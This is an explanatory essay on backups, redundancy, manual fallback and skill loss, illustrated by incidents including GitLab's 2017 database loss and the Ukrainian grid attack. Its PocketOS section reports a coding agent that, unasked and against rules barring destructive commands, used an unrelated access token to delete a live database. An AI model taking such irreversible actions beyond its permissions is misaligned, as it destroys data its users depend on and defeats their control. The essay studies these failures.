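GitLab runs an online service where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On 31 January 2017, an engineer there deleted most of the main database by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge of activity had broken the link between the main database and its live duplicate, and engineers wiped the duplicate to rebuild it. When the rebuild stalled, one of them tried to clear the duplicate's files again but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of the original 300 gigabytes remained, according to GitLab's first published notice (2017).

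The planned protections had already failed, or were never there:

- The live duplicate was empty, because the engineers had just wiped it.
- A nightly job was supposed to save a backup to Amazon's cloud storage, but it was using the wrong version of the database software and stopped with an error each time. The error messages went out by email, and the receiving server rejected them. The engineers found the storage empty.
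- GitLab had not turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough.

Scott Sagan's warning about redundancy applies to the last of these, where staff left out one layer of protection because they trusted another that was not working. GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for it.

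Two snapshots survived, copies of the database that GitLab used to fill a practice version of its service. One was almost 24 hours old. An engineer had made the other by hand about six hours before the accident, because a test of the database needed recent data. GitLab restored the newer one, so it lost about six hours of changes instead of nearly a day's. It estimated that it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts, but the code itself was stored elsewhere and survived.

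A copy made for another purpose may be awkward to restore from. To save money, GitLab kept its practice system on slow disks, so copying the data back took about 18 hours. The practice copy also lacked the settings for sending automatic notices to customers' other systems, because GitLab removes those settings to keep tests from sending notices. Engineers had to recover them separately from the original snapshot. A planned backup, if it had worked, would probably have avoided both problems.

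### Copies kept apart on purpose

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, had planned better. It ran its systems on Google's cloud, with duplicates in two locations. In the spring of 2024, Google accidentally deleted UniSuper's subscription, which also deleted both duplicates. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that backups with another provider had minimised data loss and made restoration much easier. Members still could not log in for about two weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

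UniSuper's two locations would have protected it from a fire or flood, but they shared an account. The outside backup was deliberate redundancy, and somebody had to justify paying for it when it must have looked unnecessary because Google's duplicates were working. Depending on one account can also interrupt a service without any loss of data. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Google took Railway, which hosts other companies' software, offline in May 2026 by blocking its account.

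In September 2025 a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, where South Korean civil servants stored their working files. The system held 858 terabytes and had no copy elsewhere because, officials said, it was too large to back up. The Ministry of Personnel Management, which had required staff to keep their work on G-Drive, was among the worst affected. Its staff tried to reconstruct what they could from emails, printed documents and files still on their own computers. Civil servants who had followed the storage policy less strictly had more left to work from.

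### What agents do to spare copies

Many leftover copies exist because deleting them is not worth anyone's time. Suppose an old snapshot costs $2 a month to store, and an engineer would need half an hour, costing $50, to find out whether anyone needs it. Deleting it would take more than two years to pay for itself, so the engineer leaves it alone. If an AI agent can check for ten cents, deletion pays for itself within two days, so even a careful agent may delete the snapshot.

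An agent told to cut storage costs would probably start with files that have no listed owner and that nobody has opened for a long time. Forgotten backups fit that description well. A person or a capable agent might hesitate over a folder called "old database, do not touch", but nothing in GitLab's recovery plan gave the engineer's snapshot that kind of protection.

Automated clean-up can go wrong without AI agents, as two cases show. According to Google's explanation of the UniSuper deletion, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, staff had left one setting blank when they created the fund's system, so the software gave it a fixed term, after which it was deleted. GitLab had a rule that removed old backups after a time. While the nightly backup job was failing, that rule would have kept deleting the good backups, which probably explains why the storage was empty. An agent that checked for a newer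 backup before deleting an old one would have done better than GitLab's rule.

The evidence against AI agents is weaker than some headlines suggest. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge* a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story, in which unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the finished episodes, and that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown, but its programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this denial did not rule out AI altogether.

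*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) later reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no involvement of AI. TV4 has an interest in the matter, but its investigation is better evidence so far than the newspaper's anonymous sources, so the case should not be counted as a deletion by an agent. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

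Agents have also deleted live systems outside clean-up jobs. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment in 2025, and the software company PocketOS was left with a three-month-old backup after an agent deleted its database. These cases show why an agent's permissions matter. An agent that can delete both a live system and its backups is a common cause of failure for both, much as the passwords that NotPetya collected were at Maersk.

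Agents may also remove differences between machines without deleting anything. A company might ask one to retire old servers, reconnect disconnected machines and bring every copy up to date. It would have good reasons. Before the attack, some of Maersk's servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Steinberg and colleagues report that the company's technology managers had warned about outdated software. Old copies can also hold personal data that an organisation has no right to keep. But an agent that found the disconnected controller in Africa an hour before the attack would have seen a fault, and restoring the connection, if it could, would have exposed the machine to NotPetya.

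The strongest argument for agents is that they can do the dull work that people neglect. To test a backup properly, somebody has to restore it to an empty machine, check that the records are there and find out what went wrong if they are not. An agent could do this every night. It could have found GitLab's empty storage long before the accident, and perhaps the fault in the Swedish production company's backup. Much of this needs only ordinary software, and GitLab's list of repairs included automated recovery tests, backup monitoring and hourly snapshots. An agent would be most useful for working out why a test had failed when the cause was unfamiliar.

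More reliable backups can leave an organisation more likely to lose all its data if one agent manages every copy. In the earlier example, an organisation with three copies had a 1 in 500 chance of losing everything in a year. Suppose an agent's testing cuts each copy's own chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, but the agent has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying all three by mistake. The chance of losing everything rises to about 1 in 333. These numbers are invented, and an agent that made such a mistake less than once in 1,000 years would improve on the original arrangement. A few months of successful tests would not show how often the agent makes that mistake.

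Adding one more copy that neither the agent nor the other common causes can reach would cut the chance of losing everything to about 1 in 3,300, even if that copy failed one time in ten. Powell similarly called for offline backups at Maersk, with regular checks that they work. "There is no such thing as online backup any more," he said, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. If the agent runs those checks, the copy has to be connected, at least for a while, to something the agent controls, so a person or a separate tool with its own permissions would have to test it instead.

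## Manual operation and what staff know

A company can restore its data from a surviving backup, but somebody has to keep the power or water flowing while engineers rebuild the computers. Manual fallback means running a system by hand when its automation is unavailable. It works only if the equipment still accepts manual control and enough people who know how to operate it can reach it.

Suppose an electricity company has to switch breakers by hand at 48 substations, and each visit takes an hour including the drive. Eight crews would finish in six hours. If only four of them know how, the job takes twelve. If a dozen of the substations have no manual switch, the districts those substations supply stay without power however many crews the company sends. The company's equipment register lists the switches and its payroll lists the crews, but neither records which crews can still operate the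 switches by hand.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers at their substations. Attackers had taken over the control systems of three distributors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. To slow the recovery, they also wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours, and overwrote the built-in software of the devices that let control rooms operate breakers remotely.

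The distributors sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and they restored power within six hours. One company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security-training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. But Idaho National Laboratory found that the companies were still running substations by hand more than two months later. Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who both investigated the attack, put the loss of automation at almost a year in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*.

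The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as E&E News reported in 2016, and an American security official credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". Lee and Conway say that people often mistake the six-hour recovery for a success of cyber defence. They attribute it largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually and had dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment before. If so, routine faults had given the staff practice that helped them recover from the attack, and they would have had less of it on a grid that broke down less often.

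Soon after the attack, Lee told SecurityWeek (*Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*) that a similar attack on the United States or Western Europe would probably do less damage, but that if it did cause outages, operators there might find it harder to restore power because they relied more on automation. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company that serves one small region than for one whose equipment is spread across several states.

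The Ukrainian recovery is limited evidence of how well manual fallback would work in a larger emergency. SANS and E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low because it affected a small share of customers for a few hours. They also thought the attackers chose the three distributors partly because automation there made it possible to open breakers remotely, which would mean that automation contributed to the outage that staff ended manually.

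### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019, locking files on thousands of computers. The attack affected all 35,000 employees across 40 countries, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants, and others switched to manual operation. For the first few days everyone worked with pen and paper. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back and keep production going.

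The manual fallback worked much better in some parts of Hydro than in others. Hydro said that its energy division and the divisions that mine, smelt and roll aluminium produced close to their normal output using laborious manual procedures. The worst-hit division was Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped parts. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* reports that a week after the attack the division was at 70–80 per cent of normal production, excluding at least one unit. The excluded unit was probably the building-systems business, which was at only 40–50 per cent on 28 March and about 60 per cent in a later update that Argus Media reported. Hydro estimated the total cost at about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million.

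Photographs in Briggs's article suggest one reason for the difference. They show extrusion staff searching through paper files to complete customers' orders by hand. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but an extrusion plant makes different shapes for different customers. Staff who knew how to run the machines still needed to know which shape each customer wanted, and that information was on the computers.

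The retired workers were hidden slack, because they were off the payroll and had no duty to help. This slack also disappears over time. Someone who retired in 2015 could remember the paper system in 2019, but few people will remember it in 2035.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of knowledge disappears. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder because it removes the practice that prepared people for them.

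An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots, so the process swings around its target. Physical skills, particularly timing, fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner when they take over. They take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control.

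Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has not had that preparation. Watching the automation all day does not provide it either, because even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

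The loss of manual skills can go unnoticed for years. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest spending on training. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Doing so kept the operators in practice, though the managers presumably saw it as indiscipline.

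Uwe Friedrichsen applied the argument to AI agents in the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*. A person who supervises a group of coding agents must spot rare mistakes in plans that are nearly all correct and often run to more than 50 or 100 lines. Friedrichsen conceded that office work seldom requires a response within seconds, as a chemical plant may. But the supervisors who can spot such mistakes learned how by doing the work themselves, and there are still enough of them that the problem seems remote.

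### Doctors with and without AI

Bainbridge argued from psychology and examples from industry, but there are now measurements from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

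A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, but the researchers did not assign AI at random, and according to the review, different patients, the season or a longer trend might explain the change.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, detection rates were almost the same in the first and last phases.

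The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland the odds of finding a growth fell by 31 per cent (uncertainty range 11 to 47 per cent). For the experienced Norwegian doctors they fell by 7 per cent (uncertainty range from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise). A moderate loss of skill would fit both studies, though the growths counted differed somewhat between them.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once people stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a power company than for a hospital, because when automation fails without warning, staff begin manual work with the habits they had the day before. The Polish measurements are the closer match for that situation. The Polish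 doctors also had the advantage of still doing some colonoscopies unaided, while the staff of a fully automated control room may do no manual work at all.

### An accounting firm and trainee programmers

An IT and accounting services firm used software to automate the bookkeeping for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, until managers discontinued the program. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how this exposed a hidden loss of skill, which disrupted the firm's work. Rinta-Kahila later told iTnews, for *AI and skillsets*, that the accountants could not complete the task without the software and that clients had major problems as a result.

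*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, traces the loss to complacency among staff and managers. People became less aware of what the software was doing, stopped maintaining their own competence and checked the software's output less carefully. The researchers concluded that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss. The case covers only one firm, so it cannot show how common this is, but it shows how a company could sincerely count on a manual fallback that no longer exists.

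Recent trials with programmers concern skills that people never acquire. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and chose at random which of them could use AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, those who worked without AI took nearly twice as long on one task, but immediately afterwards 85 per cent could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used ChatGPT.

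Other subjects show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with 354 people solving fraction problems, those who had AI help did worse and gave up more readily once the help was removed. However, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in a trial with 211 people that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares the trials, notes that the people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin likewise found the lowest scores among developers who had handed the work to AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

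*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short trials like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The trials are more informative about Bainbridge's later generations of staff. If trainees delegate the work that would have taught them how a system behaves, the operator will have nobody to replace the people who learned it by hand.

### Rohde's account of masking and erosion

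Wolfgang Rohde combined several of these ideas into one account of how organisations lose skills. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, distinguishes capability masking, in which AI output makes it look as though software has replaced human ability, from capability erosion, in which the ability itself declines. The process has five steps:

1. AI produces plausible work that looks like a substitute for human work.
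2. Managers and policymakers conclude that it has replaced the underlying ability.
3. Organisations hire less, run with fewer staff and depend more on outside AI platforms.
4. Hidden costs build up: staff spend time checking output, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer trainees enter the profession.
5. The effects spread beyond individual firms, leaving organisations less resilient, careers harder to enter and power more concentrated.

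Rohde calls this a conceptual synthesis rather than a new empirical study, and doesn't claim to have measured how far the process has gone. The evidence for the steps is uneven. The accounting firm is an example of masking, but ordinary software caused it, and the programming trials make part of the fourth step plausible. None of these studies tests whether the whole sequence happens, let alone whether it makes an economy fragile.

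Part of Rohde's case rests on the weaknesses of AI coding tools. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Today's agents are far more capable than those tools, so the time savings that were illusory then may be real now. But better AI does not remove the masking problem and could make it worse, because managers who rarely see an agent fail are less often reminded why they employ people who can do the job themselves. If an agent fails only once in five years, managers could cut those people during the four budget rounds between failures.

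### Can drills preserve the skill?

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

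Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, similarly advise organisations to rehearse periods when an AI tool is unavailable or performing badly. They also suggest occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks without AI, to see whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. An accounting firm that did this every quarter would have discovered its problem before its clients noticed it.

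Regular practice probably matters more than a single course. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience training. The training had a small benefit soon after the course, but this had almost vanished at later follow-up. Those courses mostly taught people to cope with stress, so the results are only a rough guide to how well manual skills last. More encouragingly, doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial who went back to unaided work performed about as well as before.

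AI agents could make drills safer, because an agent can watch while a person runs the plant and step in if they make a dangerous mistake. Staffing is the harder problem, because a company that has cut its shifts until nobody is free to run the plant by hand can't hold drills either.

### Can agents record what staff know?

An agent can read years of logs and work orders and question employees before they retire. That would have been far too much work when the US Navy tried to record how an aircraft carrier works in the ZOG computer system. At the water plant, an agent that asked the weekend shift every Monday what had changed would have learned about the closed bypass. Everyone could then have used that record, including people who had never met the colleague who remembered the change. Later work on finding slack includes a rule for scoring how much of a job depends on such knowledge.

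Facts are easier to record than skill. Even a perfect description of how to steady an oscillating process won't teach anyone the timing. Bainbridge argued that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it when they need it. When staff record what they know, they may also leave out shortcuts that break the rules.

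If the agent has this knowledge, staff can do without it when a pump breaks, but not when the same event disables both the agent and the controls. The attackers in Ukraine destroyed the connections an agent would have needed to act. Written records help only if staff can read them during such an event, as Norsk Hydro's staff could because their files were on paper.

### Fallbacks that were already gone

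Some manual fallbacks disappeared before AI agents were available. In 2016, a representative of the big American power companies told E&E News about a "rush to automation" over the previous 15 years or so. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could be run manually because "we used to do it", which is weak evidence that it still could. Three experts who wanted simpler controls for the most important equipment recalled a worker called Fred, who was gone long before an AI agent could have replaced him. He used to sleep at the substation and change a setting whenever someone told him to.

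An AI agent can erode staff skills even at a company that has already removed its manual switches. Earlier automation operated the breakers, but a person in the control room usually still decided which ones to open and in what order. If an agent makes those decisions for ten years, the company may still have crews who can reach the substations but nobody who can safely tell them what to do there.

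Some specialists doubt that manual controls are worth the money. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, told E&E News that pursuing them at the expense of cyber defence would be "a step backward", and that companies should install better patches and write more secure code. A company with a small budget does have to choose between the two. But according to Lee and Conway, the Ukrainian distributors already had firewalls, antivirus software and patching programmes. The attackers opened the breakers using the control system's normal functions, which no patch would have removed.

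### What governments now ask of operators

Governments have begun to address the loss of skill. In December 2025 the US cyber-security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on AI in the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. They advise companies to keep people involved in important decisions, ensure that AI failures don't stop critical operations, and include AI in their incident response plans. According to Liu and colleagues, the US government's more general AI Risk Management Framework also calls for ways to override an AI system and recover from its failures.

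This is advice, so a company can ignore it or follow only part of it. An operator who approves an agent's decisions all day is involved in every one but gets no practice at making them. To preserve the skill, the company would have to schedule hours when the agent is off and the operator runs the plant, and accept slower or less efficient production during those hours.

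## Help from suppliers and delays that allow an undo

A company that loses data it cannot rebuild may still recover if someone else has a copy and is willing to look for it. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts. Crane and Railway agree on most events but disagree about how much of the damage was Railway's fault.

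### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, PocketOS had an AI coding agent working in its staging environment, a practice version of its systems. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service on Railway.
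2. It searched for an access token, a kind of password that lets software give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases.
3. It sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume holding the live database. This took nine seconds.
4. The backups listed in PocketOS's Railway account disappeared with the volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

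Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and PocketOS's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless a user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with the rest of the incident.

Within ten minutes Crane had appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. These records, kept for other purposes, served as partial copies of the bookings, and they survived the deletion because other companies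 stored them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane's post about this drew more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back and that Cooper had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper told ABC News that it took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. Crane's first post quotes an earlier reply from Cooper on X, so Cooper probably knew something was wrong before they connected. PocketOS waited about two days for the repair, which took half an hour.

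In a Railway blog post about the recovery, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, including those who set up no backups of their own. They are meant for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters. The agent's command had only made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable". Crane had good reason to think they were gone, because Railway's guide to *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups and does not mention the disaster copies. The copies that Railway had designed as redundancy were therefore hidden slack for PocketOS.

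The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens restricted to one project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made this option obvious. Crane also wanted tokens restricted to particular actions, and that complaint is still valid. A token restricted to PocketOS's live project and created only to manage web addresses could presumably still have deleted the project's database.

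### An undo on one route only

Railway had already built a protection against this kind of mistake. Until August 2025, deleting a volume was final. Railway then gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. In *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025), it said this would help people who, for example, were moving too fast or had selected the wrong environment. But the delay applied only to deletions customers made by hand on its web dashboard. Commands sent through Railway's application programming interface (API), which other software uses, still took effect at once. In *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, Railway told programmers that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

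The difference made some sense when the API's users were mostly scripts. A programmer decides in advance what a script will delete, and Abdelwahab notes that customers' automated processes relied on the API to carry out commands as given. An AI agent also uses the API, but it can confuse staging with the live system, as a hurried person might. PocketOS therefore lost the 48 hours for undoing a deletion when it gave the work to an agent, although nobody had removed that delay. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

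People who used the API had no protection either. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another paying customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether any copy survived. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups. The thread does not show whether Railway later recovered the data, but if Railway kept such backups for everyone, a copy may have existed that nobody looked for.

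After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), but data could still be lost in several other ways.

| How the data is lost | Undo before the incident | Undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a volume on the dashboard | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Someone deletes a volume through the API | None | 48 hours |
| Someone wipes a volume but does not delete it | None | None |
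| Someone deletes tables inside the database | None without a backup | None without a backup |

The third row comes from *Production Data Loss*, a May 2026 case in which a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), accidentally replaced a volume and learned that there was "no path forward" if this had wiped it. An agent emptying a disk could choose either method without knowing that only one is reversible.

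An undo period also works only if someone notices the loss in time. Suppose people take *m* hours on average to notice, and are equally likely to notice in each hour. The chance that they notice within 48 hours is then 1 − *e*^(−48/*m*). This is 98 per cent for a live database that people miss after 12 hours on average, but only 25 per cent for an archive that they miss after a week on average. If an agent deletes an archive at five o'clock on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours run out on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

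Crane asked for a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. This would prevent some deletions, but the person must predict the harm from a short description, perhaps after approving a hundred harmless requests. With a delay, people only have to notice that a database is missing, which is much easier than spotting a bad command. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosens the coupling. It requires two days of storage, and it doesn't help if the agent has permission to cut it short.

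Railway also wants agents to use routes it designed for them. Its own agent prepares destructive changes for a person to review, and its connection for outside agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent with a fixed set of tools cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

### What Railway owed and what it gave

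Railway was contractually obliged to provide very little of the help PocketOS received. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups and, with exceptions such as gross negligence, excludes liability for lost data, though PocketOS may have been on other terms. Customers on Railway's Pro plan get help "usually within 72 hours", according to its *Support* page, with no guaranteed response time. Only customers who spend $5,000 a month qualify for a promise that Railway will acknowledge an emergency within an hour. If PocketOS was on the Pro plan, a recovery by Sunday was within the usual 72 hours.

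Railway made the disaster backups for every customer as a matter of policy, but it does not seem to have customarily used them to reverse a customer's own deletion. Earlier in 2026, another customer, davidmreed, lost a volume when Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from written instructions, deleted a service by mistake. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, on Railway's forum, davidmreed was told that the company could not recover data from deletions initiated by users, including those made through Terraform.

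Crane's post spread so widely partly by luck. Railway might have recovered the data without it, since staff had been looking into the matter since Friday. mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes another case, in mid-2026, in which the normal way of restoring a backup failed and Railway's engineers found another. That customer had no viral post but kept posting on the support forum. Still, PocketOS waited two days and then had its data within half an hour of reaching the chief executive, which suggests that the case had lacked attention until then.

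A well-known rescue can mislead other customers. In early May, someone at a children's education business ran a command that destroyed the tables inside its database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same check. Someone replied on the forum that Railway had safeguards against losing a volume, and that this volume was intact. An older disaster copy might well have contained the lost tables, so policy may have been as much of an obstacle as technology. The customer accepted the answer but wrote that Railway's blog post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

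### Borrowing engineers

Colleagues within a company also depend on informal help when something fails. *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (Richard Cook and Beth Long, 2021) describes a software company that had suffered a run of overlapping incidents. Each team had an engineer on call for its own software, but some failures crossed several teams' systems, and the engineers were burning out. Eight experienced engineers and managers from different teams set up their own rota, in which each was on call one week in eight to help with any team's serious incidents.

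*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Allspaw, Long and Cook, 2021) reports that some incidents ended sooner and that the first engineers to respond were less anxious. Senior staff who were not on call could also continue their own work, whereas previously a serious incident had pulled in many of them at once.

The arrangement took up working time that no budget recorded. A team of five with one member on call for one week in eight lost a fortieth of its working time, but its workload stayed the same. Volunteers began to drop out, which put the rest on call more often. If half of them left, each remaining volunteer's team would lose a twentieth of its time. The company eventually recruited and trained new members, paid them extra, counted the work towards promotion and excused them from their own teams' on-call duty. After these changes the slack was no longer hidden, but it probably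 would not have lasted without them.

The reciprocity that Woods described helps explain why the volunteers' teams put up with lending engineers for as long as they did, since each could expect to borrow one in turn. But a small customer like PocketOS has no engineers that a large host like Railway would want to borrow, so it can offer only its fees and its good opinion. A post with millions of readers made that opinion worth much more than usual.

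The engineers being helped were sometimes slow to ask. Some were too absorbed in the problem, and others were sure they could solve it alone. One of the volunteers therefore wrote a program that called for help automatically when an incident lasted too long or became too severe. Abdelwahab argues that a person who has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Cook and Long's engineers sometimes kept going too, which suggests that the contrast is less sharp. The program is a remedy for both people and agents, and it would be easy to apply to an agent.

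### Mutual aid between electricity companies

Electricity companies in the United States have turned this kind of goodwill into written agreements. After a storm, a company whose lines are down can borrow repair crews from companies elsewhere. Customer-owned cooperatives have helped one another since the first rural electrification programmes of the 1930s, according to NRECA's *Electric Cooperative Mutual Assistance*. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned companies that supply about 220 million Americans, runs a similar programme, organised by region.

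The agreements mainly fix in advance how to ask for help, who pays and what records to keep, and companies can still refuse. *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process* describes the institute's programme as a voluntary partnership, and the institute's *Suggested Governing Principles Covering Emergency Assistance Arrangements* lets a company withdraw at any time. Utilities owned by towns and cities have their own agreement, to which the American Public Power Association (2024) added *Guiding Principles for Reimbursement and Documentation Matters*. Under these agreements, a manager who has never met anyone at the other company still knows whom to call, and the lender knows it will be reimbursed.

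Mutual aid depends on the companies that lend crews having power when the borrowers do not. If a storm hits one company in ten, there are nine possible lenders for each company in need. If it hits half of them, there is one. If it hits nine in ten, nine damaged companies must share each lender. Superstorm Sandy in 2012 affected 24 states and cut power to as many as 10 million customers, but crews could still come from more than half the country. A faulty software update, unlike a storm, isn't limited to one region and can reach customers on every continent in the same hour.

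### When everyone asks at once

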